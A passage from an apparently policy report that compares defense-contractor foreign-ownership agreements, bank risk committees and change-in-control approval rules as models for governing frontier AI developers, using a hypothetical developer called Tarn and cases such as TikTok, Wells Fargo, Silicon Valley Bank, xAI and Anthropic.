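DCSA recorded 815 security violations in fiscal year 2025, and 1,032 weaknesses were still open when the year ended. These figures cover all cleared contractors, most of which have no foreign owner. Contractors reported most of the violations themselves. These typically involved someone putting classified information on an unclassified computer, which is a fairly easy mistake to admit. A company whose owner had deliberately obtained a secret would have much more reason to stay quiet, so the lack of known losses in 1990 was only weak evidence that the agreements worked.

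### TikTok's attempt to use the same model

TikTok offered the US government a similar arrangement for a consumer app. Its Chinese parent, ByteDance, faced concerns that Beijing could obtain Americans' data or manipulate the videos they saw. Under a draft agreement from August 2022, a separate US subsidiary with government-approved directors would have held the data. Oracle, an American cloud computing company, would have hosted the app and inspected its code. The government could have shut TikTok down in the United States for certain violations.

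TikTok said it spent more than $2 billion carrying out the plan, but the government rejected the plan. Officials said that some data would still reach China, that they could not monitor compliance, and that they did not trust ByteDance. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington accepted these reasons. TikTok's code was about two billion lines long, and Oracle estimated that reviewing it would take three years. Engineers would presumably have changed much of it by then.

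In April 2024 Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or lose access to American app stores and hosting services. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. TikTok went offline for less than a day, then returned after President-elect Donald Trump promised to delay enforcement. He postponed it repeatedly over the next year. A shutdown was not a believable threat because TikTok had some 170 million American users.

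A joint venture took over much of TikTok's US business in January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi-backed investor MGX each own 15%. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just below the 20% at which the venture would legally count as controlled by a foreign adversary. Most of the seven board members are American, and Oracle is responsible for security.

The result resembles a security control agreement, with ByteDance as the minority owner. But ByteDance still licenses its recommendation algorithm to the venture, which retrains it on Americans' data, and ByteDance's own companies kept the advertising and shopping businesses. The change of ownership that the government accepted therefore still depends partly on supervision, which it had earlier rejected as inadequate.

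An AI model would be at least as hard to inspect. Engineers can read source code, slowly, but they can tell much less about how a model will behave from its weights, the huge set of numbers it learns in training. An agreement for an AI developer would therefore have to focus on who can use and change the model.

### Putting a domestic founder in the foreign owner's place

If a law required Tarn to sign a special security agreement with a regulator, and treated its founder like a foreign owner, the rules on outside directors would probably be the most useful part. The founder could no longer fill Tarn's committee with friends, because the regulator would have to approve the members and could block their removal. The members would also have a duty that took priority over the share price.

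At Tarn, though, outside directors would need to outnumber everyone else on both the board and the committee. A typical board under a special security agreement might have three outside directors, two officers and two representatives of the owner. The officers of a foreign-owned contractor are Americans with clearances who may feel little loyalty to the parent company, but Tarn's officers would work for the founder. If the founder and an ally held the owner's two seats, they and the officers could outvote the outside directors by four to three.

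A technology control plan could protect Tarn's weights by listing everyone who may copy or retrain an unreleased model, requiring two people to approve each copy, and requiring a log that the committee could read without asking management. AI developers already restrict access to their weights because they fear theft, so many of these controls exist, but applying them to the chief executive would be new.

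The affiliated operations plan would also work well for AI developers, since leaders such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk have interests in other companies. An independent committee could vote on each contract between a developer and its founder's other companies, and review any loan of staff or computing power between them.

Other parts of the defense-contractor approach depend on the owner being outside the company. BETA can log every meeting with a Qatari investor because such meetings are rare, but Tarn's founder meets engineers all day and needs to know what the next model can do. It is also easier to restrict access to classified documents than to an AI model, because most employees can do their jobs without the documents, while a developer's staff may use its best model every hour. The main danger with a secret is that it leaks, but a founder could misuse a model just by giving it instructions,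 so rules on use would have to accompany any barriers around the weights.

A proxy agreement would go much further. Tarn's founder would keep the shares and the profits, but three outsiders would cast the votes and could appoint a new chief executive. Few legislators would impose that on a founder who had done nothing wrong. A proxy agreement might work better as a penalty for serious misuse, because it would end the founder's control without closing the company or confiscating anyone's stock.

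Finding a sanction is the harder problem. A contractor that depends on classified work needs its clearance to stay in business, but an AI developer with millions of other customers might manage without one. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March 2026 and had moved at least two thirds of its AI work off the company's models by June, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic still listed on the stock market in November. A Commerce Department order that did not depend on the government being a customer had a faster effect. It barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and the company took both offline.

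The Pentagon has proposed extending FOCI reviews to some unclassified defense contracts worth more than $5 million, as the law firm Dechert explains. The public comment period given in the Federal Register's *Mitigating Risks Related to Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence* (2026) closed on July 6. The proposed rule could apply to AI developers that sell ordinary software to the military, but it would still cover only foreign influence, and a developer could avoid it by giving up the contracts.

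A law for all frontier developers would need penalties that hurt companies with no government business. It could make a license to train or sell the strongest models depend on compliance, but TikTok's brief shutdown suggests that officials would hesitate to shut down a service that millions of people use. Smaller penalties would be easier to use. A regulator might fine the company, suspend the founder's access to unreleased models or, in the worst cases, hand the founder's votes to proxy holders. The regulator would also need enough inspectors to find violations that the company had not reported.

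These directors would be a poor defense against capture by the government itself. If an official ordered Tarn to compile files on the ruling party's opponents and called it a matter of national security, directors with a duty to the national interest might feel obliged to help. The Pentagon may end or prolong BETA's agreement only for national security reasons, but it also has the final say on what the agreement means. A law for AI developers could give outside directors a narrower duty, such as preventing anyone, including officials, from using the models for covert political work, and could leave disputes about that duty to a court.

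## Bank risk committees and independent chief risk officers

A large US bank must have a chief risk officer and a board committee that oversees risk. The chief risk officer is a senior executive who measures the bank's risks and warns the board about them. Government examiners check whether this arrangement works. The bank cannot avoid these requirements, whoever owns it, whereas a defense contractor can avoid the rules on foreign ownership by giving up classified work.

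### Why bank law reaches into the boardroom

The federal government insures deposits, up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so most customers have little reason to ask what their bank does with the money. Insurance also makes some bad bets attractive to shareholders. Suppose a bank has $90 billion from insured deposits and $10 billion from shareholders, and is considering an investment that is equally likely to gain $15 billion or lose $20 billion. On average the investment loses $2.5 billion. But the shareholders can't lose more than their $10 billion, so on average they gain $2.5 billion and the insurance fund loses $5 billion.

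A director who thought only of shareholders might approve that investment, and outsiders might not object in time. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) points out that outsiders struggle to tell whether high returns come from skill or from a danger that has not yet appeared. When the danger does appear, it also hurts people who never had a vote, such as workers whose employer can't access its payroll account.

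An AI developer has no insured deposits, but its shareholders could likewise profit from a risky model while people outside the company bore most of the harm.

### What Dodd-Frank requires

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, after the financial crisis. Section 165(h) requires the US Federal Reserve to make large, publicly traded bank holding companies (companies that own banks) set up risk committees. The committee oversees risk across the whole company and must include at least one risk management expert. The requirement originally applied to companies with at least $10 billion in assets, but Congress raised the threshold to $50 billion in 2018.

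The Federal Reserve set the detailed requirements in Regulation YY and added one for a chief risk officer, whom section 165(h) does not mention. In the regulation, 12 CFR 252.22 applies to companies with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, and 252.33 applies to larger ones. eCFR's *Enhanced Prudential Standards (Regulation YY)* (2026) shows both tiers in force in July 2026.

Under section 252.33 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), the committee must have a charter approved by the board, and its only job must be overseeing risk. It must report directly to the board, meet at least quarterly and keep full records of its decisions. At least one member must have experience managing risk at a large, complex financial firm. The chair can't be an officer or employee of the company, or have been one in the previous three years, and can't be a close relative of an executive.

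The chief risk officer sets company-wide risk limits and monitors whether each business keeps to them. The officer must report weaknesses and new dangers to the committee, and make sure the company fixes the weaknesses promptly. The officer's pay must be consistent with giving an objective assessment, which would probably rule out a bonus based on trading profits.

The Code of Federal Regulations also requires the officer to report directly to the committee and the chief executive. An unwelcome warning might never reach the directors if the officer reported only to the chief executive, and an officer who reported only to the committee might learn of a major deal after management had agreed to it.

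Under these rules, a determined chief executive could still have some influence over risk oversight. The independence test applies only to the committee's chair, so executives on the board could be members. Regulation YY does not protect the chief risk officer from dismissal or let the officer veto a transaction.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fills part of that gap with guidelines known as heightened standards. They began as an informal program in 2010, which the agency formalized in 2014 (OCC, 2025). They apply to the bank itself and separate the units that take risks from the units that measure those risks and from the auditors who check both. The board approves a written statement of how much risk the bank will accept, with numerical limits. The board or its risk committee must also approve the appointment, pay and removal of the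 head of risk management, so the chief executive can't fire that person without approval.

In December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the threshold for these standards from $50 billion to $700 billion. That would cut the number of covered banks from 38 to eight, according to Orrick's *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight* (2026). The other 30 could then let their chief executives dismiss the head of risk without asking the board. As of early September 2026, the OCC (2026) had not listed the change among its final rules.

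### How supervision makes the rules bite

Government examiners enforce these rules, so nobody has to sue the bank. The largest banks have teams of examiners assigned to them all year, who can read internal documents and question staff. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision and Regulation Report* (2026), examiners who find a serious weakness send management and the board a "matter requiring attention", a written notice that describes the problem and what the bank would look like once it had fixed it. More urgent problems get a "matter requiring immediate attention". If the weakness is serious enough, the Federal Reserve can lower the bank's rating or begin an enforcement action.

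The notices and ratings are confidential. A public warning could start a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money before others do. But secrecy also stops shareholders and the public from finding out that a bank has ignored its examiners for years.

Regulators can order a bank to stop a practice, fine it or limit its growth. They can also remove a director or executive and ban that person from banking. A removal order requires three things: misconduct, such as a breach of fiduciary duty; harm to the bank or its depositors, or a gain for the person responsible; and dishonesty or a willful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. John Stumpf, a former chief executive of Wells Fargo, accepted a lifetime ban and a $17.5 million penalty from the OCC in 2020, more than three years after he left the bank.

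Supervisors have recently narrowed what they will act on. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve told examiners to concentrate on serious threats to a bank's finances and give less priority to procedures and paperwork. In February 2026 it began reviewing its outstanding notices, and closed or downgraded some that did not fit the new approach. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation went further in August with a binding rule. According to the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the two agencies can now issue a notice only for an actual violation of banking law or for an imprudent practice that has caused material financial harm or could reasonably be expected to. To bring an enforcement action over an unsafe practice that has not yet caused such harm, they must show that the harm is likely rather than merely possible.

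Banks had complained that examiners obscured real dangers with trivial criticisms, and the new rule may help. But weak governance usually shows up in procedures and paperwork long before it causes losses.

### The cap on Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. The scandal became public in September 2016. Wells Fargo had a risk committee and a chief risk officer at the time. But a 2017 investigation by the bank's independent directors found that the risk officer for the division that opened the accounts reported mainly to the head of that division.

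On February 2, 2018, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, which *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues* (Schroeder and LaCapra, 2018) put at $1.95 trillion in assets. The bank could still take deposits from customers and lend to them. The Federal Reserve explained in *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) that the bank had pursued growth without managing its risks, and that weak systems had kept serious problems from reaching the board.

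The Federal Reserve made every director sign the order. It also told the directors in writing that the board had fallen short, and published letters criticizing Stumpf and the former lead independent director by name. Wells Fargo agreed to replace four directors that year, although the order did not require it, as Paul, Weiss' *Implications of the Federal Reserve's Enforcement Action Against Wells Fargo* notes. The law firm called the action unprecedented.

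Wells Fargo expected the cap to reduce its 2018 profit by $300 million to $400 million, less than 2% of its 2017 earnings. The cost rose each year as competitors grew and Wells Fargo could not. To get the cap lifted, the bank had to improve its governance and risk management and have an outside firm review the changes. The Federal Reserve then made its own assessment and announced on June 3, 2025, that it had removed the cap, more than seven years after imposing it (Federal Reserve, 2025). It ended the rest of the order in March 2026, after a second outside review found that the improvements worked (Federal Reserve, 2026).

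Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, credited management, the board and strict supervision together, according to regreport.info's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). The cap on the bank's growth probably worked because the Federal Reserve could leave it in place. Closing Wells Fargo would have caused a panic, and the bank could have paid a fine in a day, whereas the cap gave the directors a reason to keep working on the problem. Still, the Federal Reserve imposed it 17 months after the scandal broke and years after the misconduct began.

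### Do risk officers make banks safer?

Ellul and Yerramilli studied 72 listed bank holding companies, which held 78% of US banking assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they combined six facts about each company into an index of how strong its risk management was. Four concerned the chief risk officer: whether the company had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the company's five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with experience in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average.

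They then compared each company's index with its "tail risk" in the following year, which was the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days. Across the sample, this averaged 4.7%. Companies with a higher index had lower tail risk, after the economists allowed for size and other differences. Companies that scored well in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during the crisis of 2007 and 2008. By 2008 every company in the sample had a chief risk officer, including those that did badly, so the officer's standing probably mattered more than the title.

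But the pattern could arise even if risk officers had no effect, because a cautious board may both avoid dangerous loans and hire a powerful risk officer. The economists found some support for this idea. Banks that had taken the greatest tail risks during Russia's 1998 financial crisis still had weaker risk management over the next decade, which suggests that their culture had not changed. The economists therefore compared each bank with itself in other years, which removes any fixed difference in culture, and stronger risk management still went with lower risk. They concluded that a change in a bank's appetite for risk could not explain the whole result.

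A legal mandate offers a better test because it forces banks that didn't want risk committees to create them. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) found that banks forced by Dodd-Frank to create a committee did not become less risky afterwards. Banks that had set one up voluntarily did have lower risk, especially if its members had more expertise. Naveen Daniel and coauthors also found that the mandate had no effect on risk, according to LeBow College of Business' *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2023). Other researchers studying the same law found that new committees did reduce risk, so the question isn't settled.

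In an earlier summary of *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, Stulz (2021) reported that most of the banks Dodd-Frank covered already had a committee, which limits these tests. The law changed only a minority of banks, and they may have been the ones with least to gain. Stulz and colleagues also interviewed 20 committee chairs and concluded that the committees actively monitored management, but that tasks required by regulators got in the way. A legislature that required AI developers to have risk committees could easily repeat that mistake by filling the committees' agendas with compliance reports.

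Risk officers may even make matters worse. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin 2017) examines why banks bought more new, untested derivatives after appointing chief risk officers. The sample was the 157 largest US banks, according to Ncontracts' *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017). The paper suggests that the officers arrived wanting to maximize returns for a given level of risk, which favored derivatives, and that traders policed themselves less once someone else was responsible for risk. Engineers at an AI developer might likewise be less careful if they assumed that a safety committee would catch anything serious.

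All these studies measure financial risk. Wells Fargo's fake accounts would barely have affected its share price on the worst days of the year, and a founder's secret use of a model might not affect an AI company's share price at all.

### How Silicon Valley Bank failed

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 8, 2023, it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Most of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money. They took out $42 billion on March 9, and regulators closed the bank on March 10.

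The bank had a risk committee, but it had no chief risk officer from the end of April 2022 until late December. Interest rates rose quickly in those months, and nobody had the job of insisting that the bank protect itself. But the vacancy alone doesn't explain the failure, because the bank had bought most of the bonds while the previous officer was still in the post.

Supervisors had found many problems at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed. Barr later told Congress that in late 2021 they issued six findings about how the bank would cope if customers withdrew their money. In May 2022 they issued three more, about weaknesses in board oversight, risk management and internal audit. That summer they lowered the bank's management rating, which brought some limits on expansion, and in November they issued a finding on interest rates. When the bank failed, it had 31 open findings, about three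 times as many as similar banks had, and supervisors were still preparing an enforcement action.

Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led a review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure. The Federal Reserve (2023) first blamed the bank's directors and managers for failing to manage its risks. It also found that its own supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was becoming, and had not done enough to make it fix the problems they found. Looser rules after 2018 and a shift towards less assertive supervision, it concluded, had made the supervisors less effective. bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, considered the findings about this shift the most interesting but also the vaguest. The review said that stricter rules would probably have made the bank more resilient, as regreport.info's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision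 lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) reports, but it did not say they would have saved the bank.

The review found that when the bank's own models showed too much risk from rising interest rates, management changed the models' assumptions. This lowered the measured risk but did not make the bonds any safer.

### What an AI version would need

Bank supervisors can argue with a bank about its assumptions because both sides agree on what they are measuring, which is how much money the bank could lose and whether it has enough to survive. AI developers and governments have no equally settled measure of how dangerous a model is. If each developer writes its own tests and thresholds, as OpenAI's management does, it can do what Silicon Valley Bank did and relax a threshold that a model is about to cross. To prevent this, a regulator would need to approve the tests, or at least any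 change to them.

Some measures of misuse would be simpler than measures of a model's abilities. Tarn could report how much computing power each internal project used, who approved it, and how much went to projects whose purpose the risk officer could not confirm. The founder's campaign against the senator might appear in that last figure even if nobody at Tarn dared to complain.

Someone outside the company would have to check the figures. Resident examiners at an AI developer could inspect computing logs and speak to engineers without asking the chief executive. There are so few frontier developers that one small agency could cover them all. But it would have to compete for staff with developers that could pay several times as much, and some examiners might go easy on a company they hoped to join. Giving examiners access to a model's weights would also increase the number of people who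 could leak them.

The regulator would need power to act before harm was certain. If an AI law copied the August 2026 banking rule, an examiner who thought a model had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe could not bring an enforcement action, because the harm would not be likely. A test based on the company's finances would be worse, since covert work for a politician could be very profitable. An AI statute would need its own definition of an unsafe practice, which should include secret use of a model and attempts to evade the company's internal checks.

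A version of the Wells Fargo cap could be a useful penalty. A regulator could freeze the computing power a developer uses to train new models until the company repaired its governance. Customers could keep using the existing models, so officials would not face the outcry that made them reluctant to shut down TikTok. The freeze would hurt a developer far more than the cap hurt Wells Fargo, because a few months' delay can put a developer behind its competitors. It would not stop anyone from misusing an existing model, so the regulator would also need the power to suspend an executive's access or remove the executive.

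Confidential supervision also lets officials pressure a company without the public knowing. Examiners used to criticize US banks over "reputation risk", which was vague enough to cover almost any unpopular customer. The Federal Reserve dropped it from examinations in June 2025 and later proposed a formal ban on pushing banks to reject customers for their lawful political views. An examiner at Tarn could similarly hint that the company's next review would go better if its model stopped criticizing the government. Publishing every notice after a year or two would make such pressure harder to hide, and AI developers, unlike banks, have no depositors who might panic at the news.

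Even with these additions, a risk committee would do little to stop a determined controlling owner. Congress designed bank committees to limit losses at companies whose managers might be greedy or careless, and assumed that directors would want to hear about danger. An owner with most of the votes can replace directors who ask awkward questions, and the new directors can approve the removal of the chief risk officer, even if the committee still meets every quarter and keeps full records. Banking law deals with such owners mainly by requiring a regulator's approval before they take control. A statutory safety committee for AI developers would need members whom the owner could not replace.

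## Approval of new owners in banking, insurance and other critical industries

Anyone who wants to take control of a US bank must first give a federal regulator the chance to refuse. The regulator can turn down a buyer who has a record of dishonesty or knows too little about banking, even if the buyer is American and every shareholder wants to sell. Insurers and nuclear plants have similar rules, known as change-in-control approval. A version for AI companies would let officials examine the foreign state that wanted 15% of Tarn before that state had a director on the board.

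### How bank regulators define control

The Change in Bank Control Act of 1978 requires a buyer to give 60 days' written notice before acquiring control of a bank. When the buyer is a company, the Bank Holding Company Act usually applies instead. It requires the Federal Reserve's prior approval for any action that would make a company a bank holding company (OpenJurist).

Under the 1978 act, a buyer who would hold 25% or more of any class of a bank's voting shares must give notice. Regulators presume that a buyer who would hold at least 10% is taking control if the bank's stock is registered under federal securities law, as a listed company's is, or if nobody else would hold more of that class. eCFR's *Transactions requiring prior notice* lets the buyer contest this presumption.

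Regulators add together the shares of people who act in concert. They presume that close relatives, companies under common control, and people who have agreed how to vote are acting in concert. So the foreign state could not have avoided a 10% test by splitting its stake in Tarn among three funds it controlled.

The Bank Holding Company Act has broader tests. Under the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), a company also has control if it can decide the election of most of another company's directors, or if the Federal Reserve finds that it has a "controlling influence" over the other company's management or policies. *Rebuttable presumptions of control of a company* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021) lists facts that create a presumption of control, such as owning a third of the other company's total equity, even if none of those shares can vote.

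Business ties matter more as an investor's votes increase. An investor with 5% of a class of a company's voting securities is presumed to control the company if its dealings with the company make up 10% of the company's annual revenue or expenses. That threshold falls to 5% for an investor with 10% of a class, and to 2% for an investor with 15%. An investor with 5% of a class is also presumed to have control if it supplies the chief executive or a quarter of the directors.

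### What a buyer discloses, and why regulators refuse

*Notice of Acquisition of Control* (2019), a manual for staff at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), describes the process for buying control of a bank. Buyers submit fingerprints for the FBI, a personal history and a statement of their finances. They must disclose any plan to merge the bank, sell its assets or change its business. They announce the purchase in a local newspaper, and the public normally has 20 days to comment. The regulator has 60 days to decide, which it can extend to as many as 180. If it misses the deadline, the purchase may go ahead.

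Bank regulators can refuse a purchase if it would harm competition or the deposit insurance fund, if the buyer's finances might endanger the bank, or if the buyer withholds information. They can also refuse if the buyer fails a fit-and-proper test of "competence, experience, or integrity".

That test decided a case about the Pigeon Falls State Bank in Wisconsin. In 1988 the FDIC banned George Sletteland, the bank's main owner, from any involvement in it. The day before the ban took effect, he put his shares in a trust that let his 26-year-old son, Peder, vote them. This gave Peder 41.2% of the votes. The FDIC refused to approve the change. Peder had no degree, and his only banking experience was summer work as a teenager. He had also overstated the value of his interior decorating business and failed to disclose a $5,000 loan from one of his father's ventures.

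In *Peder B. Sletteland, Petitioner, v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, Respondent* (1991), Judge Ginsburg upheld the FDIC's refusal because Peder lacked competence and experience. She accepted that the FDIC could hold a controlling shareholder to the same standard as a manager, because a controlling shareholder can largely choose the directors, who choose the managers. The FDIC had to show only that the evidence pointed to future problems, not that Peder had already harmed the bank. The court did not decide whether the trust was a sham, but an AI regulator would have to expect banned founders to hand their votes to relatives.

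### Britain, insurers and nuclear plants

State regulators approve new owners of US insurers, and most states presume control at 10% of the votes. Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 requires a buyer to get approval before reaching 10% of the shares or votes in a bank or insurer, and again at 20%, 30% and 50%, so regulators can reconsider an owner whose power is growing. A smaller stake also needs approval if it brings significant influence over management.

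British regulators examine the buyer's reputation and finances, and the reputation and experience of anyone who will run the business. They also consider whether they could still supervise the firm effectively and whether there are signs of money laundering. They have 60 working days to decide, and can pause that period once to request information. If they do not respond in time, the purchase is treated as approved, as in the United States.

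The sale of a US nuclear plant is blocked, rather than approved, if the regulator does not respond. Nobody may transfer a reactor license, even indirectly by selling the company that holds it, until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission consents in writing. The commission checks whether the new owner has the skill and money to run the plant safely, and whether a foreign interest would control it. The same rule would suit an AI regulator with few staff, because a missed deadline would not let an unsuitable owner take control of a powerful model. But it would also let the regulator block a sale by ignoring it, so a court would need the power to order a decision.

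### Reviews that cover only national security

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. It has no power over American buyers, even dishonest ones. The president can block a foreign deal or undo one that has already closed. In 2019, after CFIUS raised concerns, the Chinese company Kunlun agreed to sell the dating app Grindr, which held sensitive personal data about Americans.

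Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 applies to British as well as foreign buyers. Anyone buying more than 25% of a company in certain sensitive fields, including parts of AI, must get government clearance first, or the purchase is void. But ministers can intervene only to protect national security, so they would find it hard to refuse a British buyer whose only fault was a history of cheating business partners, whereas a bank regulator could easily refuse that buyer.

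### A bank-style test for three AI transactions

The comparison below applies the 25% voting test to three situations at AI developers. It splits Musk's combinations in two because the results differ.

| Transaction | Votes | Share of the stock | Does the 25% test catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX buys xAI | All | All | Yes |
| SpaceX merges with Tesla | Musk keeps a majority | Depends on the terms | Only if xAI's parent gets a new owner |
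| Amazon invests in Anthropic | None at present | 14.6% | Only if convertible shares count as votes |
| Anthropic's founders receive the Class F share | 50.1% | None | Yes |

xAI bought X, Musk's social network, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI the following February. Under the Bank Holding Company Act's approach, SpaceX would have needed approval as xAI's new parent, even though Musk controlled both companies. A regulator could have asked what SpaceX planned to do with xAI's models and who would supervise their use. Banking law would also have created a bigger obstacle, because it generally stops a company that owns a bank from running a commercial business such as launching rockets.

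A merger between SpaceX and Tesla might escape the same test, depending on which company bought the other. Mullick reported that Musk would have 56% of the combined votes, but Parekh (2026), in *AI*, suggests that he could have about 74% if SpaceX's ten-vote shares keep their extra votes. Either way, Musk would still control xAI. If SpaceX bought Tesla, xAI would keep the same parent and controlling shareholder, so nobody would need approval. If Tesla bought SpaceX, Tesla would need approval as xAI's new owner, even though the same businesses would end up together.

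SpaceX and Tesla have long shared executives and other resources, according to The Business Times' *Elon Musk's next move may be a megamerger of SpaceX and Tesla* (2026). A merger could make it even easier for Musk to direct xAI's models to other businesses. An AI statute could therefore require approval whenever a developer merges with another company that its controller runs, no matter which company is formally the buyer.

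Amazon's stake in Anthropic is harder to classify, because its Class N shares generally gain votes when Amazon sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Under the Federal Reserve's rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Control over securities*, an investor with convertible shares is treated as already controlling the votes they would carry after conversion. The rule makes an exception for shares that can convert only after certain transfers, such as a wide public sale or one in which no buyer gets 2% or more of a voting class. Without those limits, an investor could sell a large block of votes to a buyer of its choice. Class N shares seem not to qualify for the exception, because they can gain votes in a wider range of sales.

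*Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts Amazon's holding at 1.94 billion shares, which implies a total of about 13.3 billion. The Federal Reserve's method leaves out other investors' convertible shares, including Google's 1.77 billion, so Amazon would have at least 1.94 ÷ (13.3 − 1.77), or about 17%, of Class A. Amazon also has notes that would raise its holding to 3.48 billion shares if all were converted, but it can convert them only while its stake is no more than 12%, a limit it chose not to waive for the listing. If regulators counted the notes anyway, Amazon would have about 27%, above the 25% line.

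Even at 17%, Amazon's business with Anthropic would create a presumption of control. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, an average of $11 billion a year. That is above the 2% threshold unless Anthropic's annual expenses exceed $550 billion.

Anthropic could probably avoid this result by narrowing the conversion terms. An investor with less than 5% of the votes can have large business ties to a company without triggering the presumptions of control based on those ties. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb noted that the Federal Reserve's rule gave such investors much more flexibility, even with nonvoting stakes as high as 33%. Under this rule, a cloud provider with less than 5% of the votes could own 30% of an AI developer and supply all its computing power, and the Federal Reserve would have to prove control from the particular facts.

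An investor that supplies an AI developer's computing power could delay a training run, which might give it more influence than a tenth of the shareholder votes would. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud providers may put their own computing needs, or those of competitors they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's. Sales through the providers' marketplaces also made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Using several providers limits the power of each, so an AI regulator should ask how quickly a developer could replace the investor's computing power, as well as how many shares the investor owns.

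Anthropic's Class F share is the easiest case for an approval rule to cover, provided the rule counts votes, because the founders' company owns all of a voting class. A rule based on economic ownership would miss the share, and the seven founders' ordinary shares amount to only about an eighth of the company. Under a bank-style law, a regulator could have examined all seven founders before Anthropic issued the share.

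As founders leave, their power could pass to fewer people without anyone buying stock. The FDIC's rules are a partial model because they require a person who gains control through someone else's action to notify the agency within 90 days. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would need approval under a bank-style test because it elects most of the directors. Approval would let a regulator reject an unsuitable trustee, but it would also give the government influence over a body that is supposed to be independent.

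### What AI law requires so far

No US statute requires a domestic buyer to get approval specifically for taking over an AI developer. The closest equivalent is California's right to 21 days' notice before OpenAI's nonprofit consents to a change of control, but that right does not include a veto.

The proposed FRONTIER Act would require large frontier developers to disclose some of their owners. It would ban them from developing or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the Commerce Department. A developer is large if it has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The bill went to two House committees on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

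The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires a privately held developer to name everyone who owns 5% or more, or who did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer must name only those who own 50% or more. Tarn would therefore have to name the foreign state that owns 15% of it if Tarn were private, but not if it were listed. The difference may exist because securities law already requires most investors with more than 5% of a listed company's voting stock to identify themselves. That requirement does not cover nonvoting shares like those Amazon holds.

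The bill does not specify whether a "50 percent or greater interest" means a share of the votes or of the profits. If it means profits, the bill would not require Meta to name Zuckerberg, SpaceX to name Musk, or Anthropic to name its founders' company, even though each of these owners has a majority of the votes. Legislators could fix this by requiring developers to name anyone who can elect a majority of the board or cast at least 10% of the votes.

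A developer must update its statement by the date it transfers ownership of a frontier model or the information changes materially. A developer without a current statement would pay $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is about 1% of the average annual AI spending of the smallest developer covered. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a public register of developers but no power to reject an owner. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also addresses disclosure, in a section on large developers.

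### Founders who already have control

A rule that applied only to new owners would leave Zuckerberg in charge of Meta and Musk in charge of xAI. The FDIC's rules similarly exempt a person who has held at least 25% of a voting class since the bank opened. But regulators examine a bank's founders before it opens, because it needs a charter and deposit insurance. AI developers can start work without a comparable check.

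Silvio Berlusconi's stake in an Italian bank shows how hard it can be to apply a rule on purchases to an existing owner. After Berlusconi, a former prime minister, was convicted of tax fraud in 2013, the authorities told his holding company to sell its shares in the financial group Mediolanum beyond a 9.9% stake. A&O Shearman's *Background to the Finvinvest decision* recounts that an Italian court annulled that decision in 2016. By then, Mediolanum had merged into its own subsidiary, Banca Mediolanum. The European Central Bank treated Berlusconi's resulting stake as a new acquisition and refused to approve it.

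A lower EU court upheld the refusal because of the conviction (General Court of the European Union's *Judgment in Case T-913/16 Fininvest and Berlusconi v ECB* (2022)). The EU's highest court reversed the decision two years later because it found that Berlusconi had only kept a stake he acquired before the relevant rules became law (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Prudential supervision of credit institutions* (2024)). There was therefore no acquisition to refuse, and his fitness no longer mattered.

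An AI statute could avoid this problem by covering existing owners. British financial regulators can object to an existing owner on the same grounds as a new one, freeze the owner's votes and ask a court to order a sale. Legislators could give current founders two years to pass a similar test. Forcing a founder to sell would probably lead to long constitutional litigation in the United States, so suspending a founder's votes after proven misconduct would be more realistic.

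Founders also restructure their companies often enough to give a regulator many chances to intervene. In 2026 alone, xAI got a new parent company, SpaceX went public, and Anthropic created the Class F share. If each such change required approval, the objection about existing founders would be much weaker.

### Can officials judge character fairly?

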